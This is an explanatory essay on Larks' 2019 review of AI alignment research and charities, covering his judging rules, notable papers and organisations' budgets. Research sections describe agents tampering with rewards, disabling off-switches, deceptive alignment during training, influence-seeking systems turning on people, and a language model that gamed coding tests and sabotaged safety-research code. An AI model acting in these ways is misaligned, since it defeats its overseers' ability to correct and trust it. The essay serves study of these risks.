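# Larks' 2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

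## What the 2019 review is and how it judges research

*2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is a guide for donors by the pseudonymous writer Larks, who has a background in institutional investment. He posted it on 19 December 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement of people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good, and on LessWrong, a related discussion site whose members have long worried about AI. It is the fourth of six annual reviews he wrote from 2016 to 2021. Larks summarises a year of research, compares each organisation's work with its budget, and ends with his own donations. He writes for donors who already take the danger from AI seriously, and links to an introduction for other readers.

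AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Larks is mainly concerned with systems at least as capable as humans, which nobody had built in 2019. People in the field worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gave the traditional argument that AI systems that act towards goals will optimise hard enough to produce extreme outcomes, which normal engineering cannot cope with. If the goal is slightly wrong, the outcome can be very wrong. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was probably the largest funder in this area, regarded Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one such risk, though they did not endorse all of it. A donor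 who accepted even part of the argument had a reason to give, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

By 2019 the field had more money and more researchers, and Larks thought both made it harder for individual donors to choose. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander, listed Larks' review alongside GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and Animal Charity Evaluators.

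Larks made the GiveWell comparison himself, and added that his role was somewhat like a securities analyst's. Both comparisons make his data sound better than it was. GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can directly measure how much a paper lowers the risk of catastrophe, as Larks had admitted in his first edition. In the comments on the 2019 post, readers discussed why no GiveWell-style evaluator existed for such charities. The answer given was that GiveWell builds explicit quantitative models on a large body of evidence, while the effects of these organisations will stay unknown for the foreseeable future. The audience was also small, because a few large funders supplied most of the money. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, did try to make numerical estimates for groups of this kind. He warned readers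 against using the results for real decisions, and counted 2 significant mistakes in his earlier evaluation of 24 grants. He also mostly skipped the organisations in Larks's reviews, so the two approaches rarely cover the same charity.

The body of the post consists of 18 entries on organisations, from university centres to the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. A typical entry has a short description, summaries of the year's papers and a paragraph on finances. The post then covers papers from elsewhere, followed by three "capital allocators", which take donors' money and choose the recipients. Larks advised against reading the post from start to finish, and he gave each paper one of 19 "un-scientifically-chosen" topic tags so that readers could search for a subject. His rules for judging research are near the end. They are largely carried over from the 2018 review, where he had put them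 at the front.

### Track records and papers

Larks worked mainly from public information and put heavy weight on what an organisation had already produced. He argued that inside information "invariably favours those you are close to socially", whereas readers can check most public information. He objected to a habit he saw among funders in the San Francisco Bay Area of finding somebody very clever who "gets it" and funding that person. He saw some merit in this but feared that it rewarded skilled talkers and the funder's friends.

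The rule favours older organisations that have already published a lot, as Larks acknowledged. He defended it by comparing charities to startups, which raise their first money from people who know the founders and sell shares to the public much later. Similarly, people who know a new charity well should fund it while strangers wait for results. In 2016 he had also said that most new groups already had enough money to operate for a few years and build a record. This is reasonable advice for a small donor, but it depends on insiders funding new groups, and a good new group without well-connected friends gets no money from insiders or strangers.

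He acknowledged the other drawback, which is that much of the field's discussion took place in private documents he could not see. The rule also has no good way to handle an organisation that keeps its results private, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group doing mathematical work on alignment, had chosen to do. And because he looked at a single year, December 2018 to November 2019, he had to hope that output does not vary much from year to year.

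When judging track records, Larks counted papers and mostly set outreach aside, for two reasons. The first was that papers are easier to measure. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, but it was hard to say who deserved the credit. That difficulty has no bearing on what outreach is worth, so his argument depends mainly on the second reason. He thought progress had to come by persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them while popular or political work does not. Counting papers favors groups with many technical authors, such as CHAI. It hurts the Future of Life Institute, which concentrates on outreach, and leaves little to say about the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hires engineers and assistants for university groups.

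The rule is in tension with his view that bringing technically talented people into the field was a major bottleneck. For this reason, he praised the workshops that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation. A commenter reasonably asked why CFAR had no entry of its own. If recruits are scarce, a method that mostly counts papers will miss some of the most useful spending.

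### The flywheel and its discounts

Larks described how papers produce recruits, a process he called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people through altruism, curiosity and the sense that something can be done. Researchers then solve some of these problems, the solutions attract more people through credibility and prestige, and the cycle repeats. On this model, a good theorem is valuable both for its content and for the people it attracts, which is a reason to favour organisations that publish technical work other researchers respect.

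The 2020 edition repeated this model, and Alex Flint called it "completely wrong" in his response, *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He argued that growth by default makes deep work harder. In a large company or codebase, most people cannot ignore the mess piling up around them, even when nothing stops them from doing something important. He accepted that the field must grow, but thought it should aim at depth and treat growth as a regrettable by-product. One reader replied that noise matters less than Flint suggested, because people who do deep work often don't read much of what others publish, and that the pressure to publish constantly does more harm. Flint then narrowed his complaint to the use of prestige to draw people in, and said he was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on the problem.

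Larks had himself given evidence for Flint's side. He wrote that the field's new respectability had brought in a lot of low-quality work, including many papers that amount to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at dealing with it. Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), one of the organisations under review, disagreed. He commented that good journals filter out bad research and improve papers through revision, and that he found significantly better work in them than outside. Baum may be right about good journals, but a lot of alignment research in 2019 came out without journal review, as blog posts, preprints and workshop papers.

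Larks largely kept to the convention of ignoring bad work, because he disliked breaking it alone and was, in his words, "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse". A donor therefore cannot tell whether he left a paper out because he thought it worthless or because he ran out of time.

Among the technical work he counted, Larks gave less credit to safety research that also makes AI systems more capable. He reasoned that there would be little risk and little haste if nobody were doing research without regard to safety. He also gave less credit to research that companies would do anyway, such as whatever a maker of self-driving cars must solve to sell cars. By the same logic, ordinary AI research can be more valuable when it draws other people towards problems that matter for safety. For example, Larks liked a proposal for a helpful assistant inside the game Minecraft because its builders would have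 to get the assistant to work out what a player wanted.

These discounts favour MIRI, because no company needs its abstract mathematics. They count against work on making present-day machine learning safer, although Larks granted that such work gets quicker feedback, while reasoning directly about superintelligent systems takes "much more faith in theoretical arguments". In the 2018 edition, he had told readers who preferred the practical approach to lean towards CHAI and those who preferred the theoretical one to lean towards MIRI. He said then that he did not know how to weigh the two approaches, and the discounts do not settle that question.

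Larks gave little credit to most strategy papers, meaning essays on how AI might develop and what to do about it, because they rarely changed his mind any more and he suspected that people in the field would write them unpaid. He made an exception for technical strategy, such as which of two alignment methods looks more promising. Flint broadly agreed, but added that some early strategy writing had been extremely useful and that doing it well is very hard. Larks still called two papers tagged "Strategy" excellent, both of which build formal models. He also noticed a bias in his own judgment, since as a non-expert he found wordy papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones, which he believed were worth much more.

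Larks judged work on near-term AI issues less favourably. He thought accidents with autonomous cars would be local and that their makers had good reasons to prevent them. He also thought fears of unemployment were exaggerated, at least until AI can do everything, and that most concern about algorithmic bias was political, though it had some connection to teaching machines human values. This view counts against centres that work mainly on present-day AI policy, such as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Some people had argued to him that safety researchers should become experts on near-term issues to gain influence for later. He doubted this because people stop regarding a task as AI once a machine does it well.

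### Policy and expert consensus

The most contestable rule concerns politics. Larks believed that governments consult outside experts when making technical policy, and that without consensus among leading machine-learning researchers "no useful policy will be enacted". He thought campaigning for regulation would look adversarial and might turn those researchers against safety in general. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably does more harm than good. The rule favours technical groups over advocacy groups and over research centres that spend their time with legislators.

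Larks could think of only one case where scientists were fairly content with punitive safety rules, nuclear power, and he explained it by noting that many of the people first worried about it were scientists. Baum, whose father worked as an engineer in that industry, replied that many nuclear scientists and engineers are unhappy with the rules, which he blamed on exaggerated fears of radiation. He offered recombinant DNA research as a better example of scientists accepting regulation. The correction doesn't affect Larks' underlying point, since Baum also thought that scientists' acceptance was the key.

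Baum also objected that much policy does not restrict anybody, since governments harmonise standards, coordinate and set directions for research. He argued that a few expert insiders could have a large effect because AI did not yet matter to voters. His institute does policy outreach, so he had a stake in the matter, though he said he spoke only for himself. Larks kept the nuclear example in 2021 and added that the regulation had basically ended progress in nuclear power.

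Later events partly test the claim about consensus. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, Larks observed that the draft targeted risky uses of AI and ignored how powerful a system was, so much of DeepMind's work would escape it. He doubted that anyone would fix this later, but legislators fixed some of it before they passed the act in 2024. The final text imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must test for and reduce large-scale risks. Researchers were nowhere near consensus at the time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismissed the idea. Larks could still answer that nobody has shown the law to be useful, but an unqualified claim that nothing gets enacted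 without consensus looks too strong.

California fits his view better. In 2024 prominent researchers disagreed over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Disagreement among experts did not prevent legislation in either place, but in California their advice seems to have influenced what kind of law could pass. The quarrel over SB 1047 also suggests that Larks had some reason to fear a fight.

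### The Bay Area and the disclosures

Larks also had a mild preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He considered the area expensive and dysfunctional, and thought nearby funders favoured its charities out of habit. This preference helps groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London, as well as GCRI, whose staff work from several places. A commenter on the 2021 edition asked for evidence rather than general complaints, such as a comparison of similar organisations in California and England, and pointed out that the Bay Area has by far the world's best record for producing technology companies. Larks replied that an organisation's location told him little more once he had read its papers, and that he had probably supported Bay Area groups more than others anyway.

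Larks disclosed several ties that bear on how far to trust the review. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, and had volunteered briefly at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. He had conflicts of interest with Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, so he declined to evaluate either. That is stricter than many reviewers would be, but it does not entirely remove the problem, because Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the work he judged. By 2021 he had more conflicts, some of them confidential, and he told readers to assume he had one with any organisation in that year's edition.

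Larks generally did not check the proofs in the papers, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. When he calls a technical paper excellent, he is judging its idea and apparent importance, so a donor who needs to know whether the mathematics is correct has to ask someone else. Before publication he showed draft entries to 12 of the 18 organisations. This catches factual errors, but it also gives the organisations a chance to lobby the reviewer. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a more recent single-author review, Zvi (2025) went further and offered to remove any organisation that asked.

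## The research it rated most highly

Larks called nine works excellent. Two came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford: an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Ryan Carey's tests of a method called quantilization. CHAI also had two, one on inferring people's values from their behaviour and one on preventing irreversible damage. MIRI had one, written with researchers from FHI and OpenAI, on goals that arise during training. DeepMind had one, on agents that interfere with their own rewards. The other three came from outside the organisations under review: a model of an AI race by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, a research overview by Jacob Steinhardt, and a Vox article by Kelsey Piper.

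Two of the nine are introductions to the field. Larks thought Steinhardt's overview had probably replaced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper Steinhardt co-wrote, as his favourite guide for new researchers, though he found the overview's coverage of the kind of problem MIRI works on a little thin. He considered Piper's article the best non-technical introduction he had seen. Five of the other seven are technical papers. The grouping by subject below is this report's, since Larks named no themes for the year.

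### Inferring values from behaviour

One way to give an AI system the right goal is to let it watch people and work out what they want. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function, the rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain it. But people make mistakes, and a system that treats every mistake as a preference will infer that a student who missed a deadline wanted to miss it.

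Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how badly they pursue it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, meaning whatever procedure turns R into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Now define another planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

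$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst option by its own standard. A rational person who loves chocolate and an anti-rational person who hates it will both eat the chocolate. Watching them for longer does not help tell them apart, because they act alike in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the system needs some assumptions about people that it cannot learn by observing them.

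Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried out assumptions of this sort. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network learned to imitate the person's planning, and the program worked backwards through the network to find the rewards that best explained the behaviour. The "people" were twelve kinds of simulated agent, some short-sighted or overconfident, moving around 14-by-14 grids. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

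The learning method averaged 89.5% when some rewards were known in advance. Assuming everyone was optimal gave 67.0%, and assuming everyone was rational with some random noise gave 79.7%.

Larks took the paper to show that an inference that is impossible in theory can work in practice, though he did not really understand why the agent did so well. One of the experiments explains why. In the version without known rewards, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, which biases it towards R and away from −R. When they skipped that step, the average score fell to roughly zero. So the impossibility result does matter in practice, and they got around it by assuming near-optimality.

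Shah and colleagues were more cautious than Larks and called their findings "mixed". When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning program earned 98.1% of the maximum and the learned planners about 87%, so they judged that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact program failed badly on some of the noisy agents and averaged only 71.9% across all twelve.

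Larks was sceptical of using behaviour known to be optimal as a starting point, since people are often most irrational about the most important things, such as love. But the method can use tasks that people do badly, as long as researchers know what they want. His doubt is a better objection to the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because someone who plans a route sensibly may still plan a marriage very badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is strong.

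### Limiting the damage from a wrong goal

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already smashed the equipment. Its method therefore penalises the agent for changing how well it can pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Smashed equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

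For each auxiliary reward function $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

AUP stands for attainable utility preservation. The top of the fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing. The bottom puts this on a common scale, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

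The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch lets it keep all its abilities. This is a large gain compared with doing nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small gridworlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. In another, it had to avoid disabling its off-switch. The full method passed all five tests, while an ordinary reward-maximising agent passed two. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The method worked with as few as five random auxiliary goals.

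Larks was impressed but could not see how random goals avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann had found. The method avoids it by never trying to infer what anybody wants. It assumes that an action that wrecks the agent's ability to pursue random goals usually wrecks its ability to pursue the intended one too. Five toy environments are weak evidence that this holds in the real world. Designers also have to choose λ, and when it was above 1 the agent never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the penalty with a method that adjusts λ while the agent runs and limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

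Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed before the review year, makes an agent safer by having it optimise less hard. An agent that picks the best action according to a flawed score will tend to pick one that exploits the flaw. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human would take, ranks them by the score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

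This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. So for any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

If humans cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 will cause one at most once in ten thousand, even if nobody can say in advance what the disaster would be. This bound covers only a single choice, and if an agent samples again at every step, the hundredfold increase in risk can compound.

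*How useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming* (Carey, 2019) proved further results and tested quantilization on modified versions of standard simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and video pinball. Quantilization improved true performance fairly well when the agent had only a flawed score to work from. Larks described the tests as plausible real-life scenarios, which overstates the realism of video pinball. He worried that the quantilizers sometimes did worse than plain imitation, and suspected that the optimisation algorithms did not suit the tasks. The worry is reasonable because imitation is safer, so a quantilizer has to outperform it to justify the extra risk.

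### Reward tampering

An agent may also interfere with a good reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent would gain from doing so. The agent can change the program that computes its reward, change the feedback that trains that program, or corrupt the program's input. Similarly, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat.

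Everitt and colleagues drew the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent has a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if it can influence it and the change would raise its reward. In the diagram, that thing must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to influence it, however capable the agent becomes, but a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

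The paper's running example is a gridworld where the agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the agent can also rewrite the scoring rule so that rocks earn points, it can affect its later rewards by changing the rule, and filling the area with rocks may score higher than finding diamonds.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, sets out a solution called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges its predicted future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by acquiring an easier one later. But such an agent may also resist designers who want to correct its reward function. One answer is to make the agent plan as if the function will never change.

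Larks found many of the solutions fairly standard within AI safety, but praised the paper for bringing them into reinforcement learning and for its breadth. This slightly undersells the paper, because its diagrams help clarify which incentives a method removes and under what assumptions, which earlier papers had often left unclear.

The problem has since appeared in the training of large language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that rewarded passing tests. The model learned tricks such as making the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. It also developed harmful behavior that nobody had trained. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. The experiment supports the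 2019 paper's concern more than its solution. Current-RF optimization requires designers to control how an agent evaluates its future, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a language model.

### Learned optimisation

Even with a perfect reward function that nobody can tamper with, training might produce a system with a different goal from the one used to train it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap gets a good result by keeping water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The training process is itself an optimizer that searches over the settings of a neural network. If it finds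 a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer.

Training selects a network for its behaviour and does not determine its internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Aiming for the door and aiming for something red earn the same reward in these mazes, so in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully head for the red objects. In the worst case, which they call deceptive alignment, a system models the training objective and performs well on it only as a means to some other goal.

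They used a toy model to explain why training might produce such systems. Suppose that the environment contains N situations, each of which needs different behaviour, and that training can apply a total amount P of optimisation. Building a network that can do an amount x of searching when it runs costs f(x). Training spreads the remainder over all the situations, so each one receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

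As N grows, the first term shrinks, but the network can still apply all of x to whatever situation it is in. More varied environments therefore favour networks that search. A preference for short programs also favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in a very long maze. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model relies on questionable simplifications.

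Larks reported the point about varied environments correctly and noted that the paper was necessarily theoretical. His definition of a mesa-optimizer was less accurate. He called it a "sub-agent" of an optimizer and compared it to a subsidiary whose parent company rewards it for the subsidiary's own profits. A reader on LessWrong objected that a mesa-optimizer is simply a trained model that implements a search algorithm, and the paper warns against the word "subagent". The comparison conveys how a mesa-optimizer's goal can differ from the goal it was trained for, but it suggests a second agent inside the network, which the theory does not require.

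In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave theoretical arguments instead of examples. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had learned to plan even though nobody had built a planning algorithm into it. They read its intended moves from its internal activity and changed its behaviour by editing those plans. This is good evidence that training can produce planning. However, the network was not pursuing an unintended goal, so the theory's more worrying claim, that trained systems could do so, needs other evidence.

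### Scenarios and growth models

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training separate systems on narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely. Eric Drexler of FHI had described a future built on such systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies will develop advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, since these make more sense to build than one general agent, and that the services could help control a general agent if somebody builds one later. Larks recommended the report, though he found it so dense that he struggled to summarise it. He objected that some teams were already working directly on general systems, and that a single system that learns everything often outperforms one with hand-crafted parts. The success of general-purpose language models has mostly supported his objections.

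In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described two ways that alignment could fail. In the first, people keep getting better at optimising what they can measure, and the results drift away from what they care about. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. These systems cooperate while people can still suppress them, then abruptly turn on people once a catastrophe has weakened human control. Neither scenario requires a single machine that rapidly improves itself, which is the classic story in the field. Larks called the post insightful.

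*Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), one of the two strategy papers among the nine, models a society that divides its resources between safety and consumption, which creates risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they spend more on safety. Survival depends on whether that spending reduces risk faster than consumption adds to it. If it does, faster growth helps by shortening the dangerous period. If it does not, extinction comes anyway. The result is about growth in general, so it does not imply that speeding up AI would be safe.

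Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, found that a winner-take-all contest attracts very few teams, which Larks considered good. The result fails if teams also try to keep their costs down, because the best team may then hold back and leave the second-best a chance. Naudé and Dimitri proposed that governments tax unsafe work and use their purchasing power to steer development.

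### The dispute over functional decision theory

MIRI researchers had developed functional decision theory (FDT) as an account of how an ideal agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second one behind. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, since your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's simulation of you, and so take only the closed box.

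The philosopher William MacAskill objected to FDT with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand one costs $100. The predictor expected you to take the right-hand box, so it put a bomb in the left-hand one and left a note telling you so. FDT still recommends the left-hand box, because people who would take it almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thought that burning to death to save $100 was plainly irrational. Larks replied that this basically begs the question about Newcomb's problem. His reply is a little hasty, since in Bomb you know what is in the box before you choose, and many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem would not take the bomb.

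Another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz, had reviewed the FDT paper for a journal that rejected it. He argued that the paper presented straw men of the rival theories, and that FDT might be a special case of causal decision theory as some philosophers understand it. Larks found most of the substantive criticism unpersuasive and counted this in MIRI's favour. But the critics convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. MIRI asked him to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted another of its papers, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. This shows that philosophers took some of MIRI's work seriously, but it doesn't address Schwarz's complaints about the FDT paper.

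## How it compared the organisations' output, budgets and reserves

Larks also asked organisations about their finances, because two groups can publish equally good papers at very different cost. Their budgets gave him a sense of average cost-effectiveness, and their reserves gave a rough sign of how urgently they needed funding. He said he weighed output against resources by judgment, and he never calculated output per dollar.

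The reserves do come from a calculation:

$$\text{reserves in years} = \frac{\text{cash and grants}}{\text{2020 budget}}.$$

Six organisations gave Larks enough figures for a clear comparison. The grant figures include money that funders had pledged but not yet paid. CHAI had about $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020, enough for about 2.2 years at that rate. Larks called this calculation "very naïve" and the results only suggestive.

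| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | 2020 budget | Cash and pledges | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,650,000 | 2.2 years |
| MIRI | $6,000,000 | $6,800,000 | $9,350,000 | 1.4 years |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | $1,125,000 | $995,000 | $1,430,000 | 1.4 years |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | $316,398 | $325,000 | $269,590 | 0.8 years |
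| Ought | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,800,000 | 0.7 years |

The Effective Altruism Foundation is the parent of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to avoid very bad outcomes from advanced AI. AI Impacts, in Berkeley, studies questions such as how soon advanced AI might arrive. Ought, in San Francisco, runs experiments on supervising AI systems.

The formula divides reserves by planned budget, so a group that plans to grow looks needier. Ought had enough money for 1.8 years at its 2019 rate of spending, and comes last in the table only because it planned to spend two and a half times as much in 2020. Such plans were also unreliable. The 2018 edition gave CHAI a 2019 budget of around $3 million, but CHAI spent $2 million. GCRI had a target of about $500,000 and spent half of that, while MIRI estimated $4.8 million and spent about $6 million. If CHAI underspent its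 2020 budget by the same proportion, its reserves would last more than three years instead of 2.2.

Runway does not work as a measure for some university groups. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which does philosophical research at Oxford, told Larks that runway was not really meaningful for it because it has to fund every employee several years in advance. Larks thought the same might be true of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose grants all ended by mid-2024. FHI did not answer his emails about donations. AI Safety Camp, whose volunteers run ten-day research camps for newcomers, seemed from its website to want donations but did not reply when he asked.

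### How much is enough

Larks was sceptical of charities that said they needed more money to hold much more than 18 months of reserves. He argued that donors can pay for next year's work next year, and that money in the bank could fund research now. He also worried that a charity with large reserves could go "rogue", since it would no longer have to convince anyone of its value.

In the 2018 edition, his limit on reserves had been one year. He reasoned that if donors insisted on smaller reserves than charities wanted, cautious charities would cut their activities to make their money last. Donors would then see even less need to give to them, and the money would go to groups that turned it into research faster. A commenter pointed out that a charity with 12 months of reserves and one annual fundraising drive comes close to bankruptcy every year. Larks answered that such a charity could raise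 nothing all year and still survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. But he conceded that this made him a "donor-of-last-resort" who relied on other December donors to give first, and he accepted 18 months as more reasonable.

Baum thought even the new limit might push senior people out of the field, since they are more likely to have a family or a mortgage and can earn more elsewhere. Nobody can promise them next year's donations, however good their work is. His own institute had reserves for 1.2 years, so he had direct experience of the problem and also a stake in the answer.

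Another commenter argued that short reserves encourage work that looks impressive quickly, and that organisations that resist this pressure are less likely to survive. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who counts one year of papers, because a group that needs his readers' donations by next December has a reason to publish before then. Larks wanted charities to depend on donors so that they would stay honest, but that dependence can also distort what they work on.

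### What MIRI spent its money on

MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019. A commenter counted 18 staff, calculated spending of about $333,000 per person, and asked where the money was going. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff and that most of the increase came from doubling the team since 2017. He expected 2019 spending to total between $5.5 million and $6 million.

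The commenter then divided MIRI's planned personnel costs for 2020 by 30 and got about $182,000. The officer said this was too high because the costs included future hires, interns and contractors. After adjusting for these, the commenter got about $142,000 per employee, which the officer called a reasonably good estimate. MIRI also expected about $0.8 million in general running costs, just over half of which was rent.

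These figures are ordinary for Berkeley, so the suspicion that MIRI paid its staff lavishly is unfounded. They don't show whether the research was worth $6 million. CHAI had twice as many papers rated excellent and spent a third as much, so by this crude measure MIRI spent six times as much per excellent paper. The comparison is unfair to MIRI, which kept most of its results private.

### The verdicts on output

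FHI and CHAI did best. Larks thought FHI had consistently produced some of the highest-quality research in the field. CHAI had published so much that he covered only the most relevant papers, and he thought it engaged with academia better than many other organisations. He found one CHAI paper useful, in which Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that an agent with a model of how people play cooperates with them better than one trained only with copies of itself.

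Larks had criticisms of both groups. An FHI paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents trained in a few environments would avoid catastrophes in new ones. Larks noted that the hazard was lava in both training and testing, and that the agent lost only one point for touching it in training. He suspected that the agents were bad at avoiding lava because the penalty was weak.

Larks thought the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was limited more by talent than by money, which was plausible after Open Philanthropy granted it $13.4 million in 2018. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. This is the institute's side of a dispute with the university, though the closure itself is undisputed. Donors reading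 Larks in 2019 had no warning of this constraint, because a budget does not show whether a university will let its institute spend the money.

MIRI said in its annual summary that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought differences between such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy each organisation is. That is sensible, but it also means MIRI's private work could hardly raise or lower his estimate.

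GCRI had impressed Larks in earlier years by producing so much on so little money. In 2018 he had thought its output might match CSER's at a fraction of the cost. GCRI's output slowed in 2019 despite its hiring a second full-time employee, which it attributed to the timing of publications and a new emphasis on quality. Larks listed three GCRI papers, one of them about AI. He listed eleven works from CSER, which had spent £801,000 in its latest financial year, but only three were mainly about AI. The others included studies of debt after the 2011 Japanese earthquake and of a replacement for soybeans in animal feed. He worried that this range of topics made CSER less effective, and considered its research too unfocused for a donor who cared about AI.

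GCRI's explanation about timing is partly reasonable. If research takes two years to appear, dividing a year's papers by the same year's budget understates the productivity of a growing organisation and overstates that of a shrinking one. CSER's director had made a similar point about the 2018 edition. He said most of his researchers had started in 2016, finished their first papers during 2017 and then waited for journals to publish them. He also listed 14 publications that Larks had missed.

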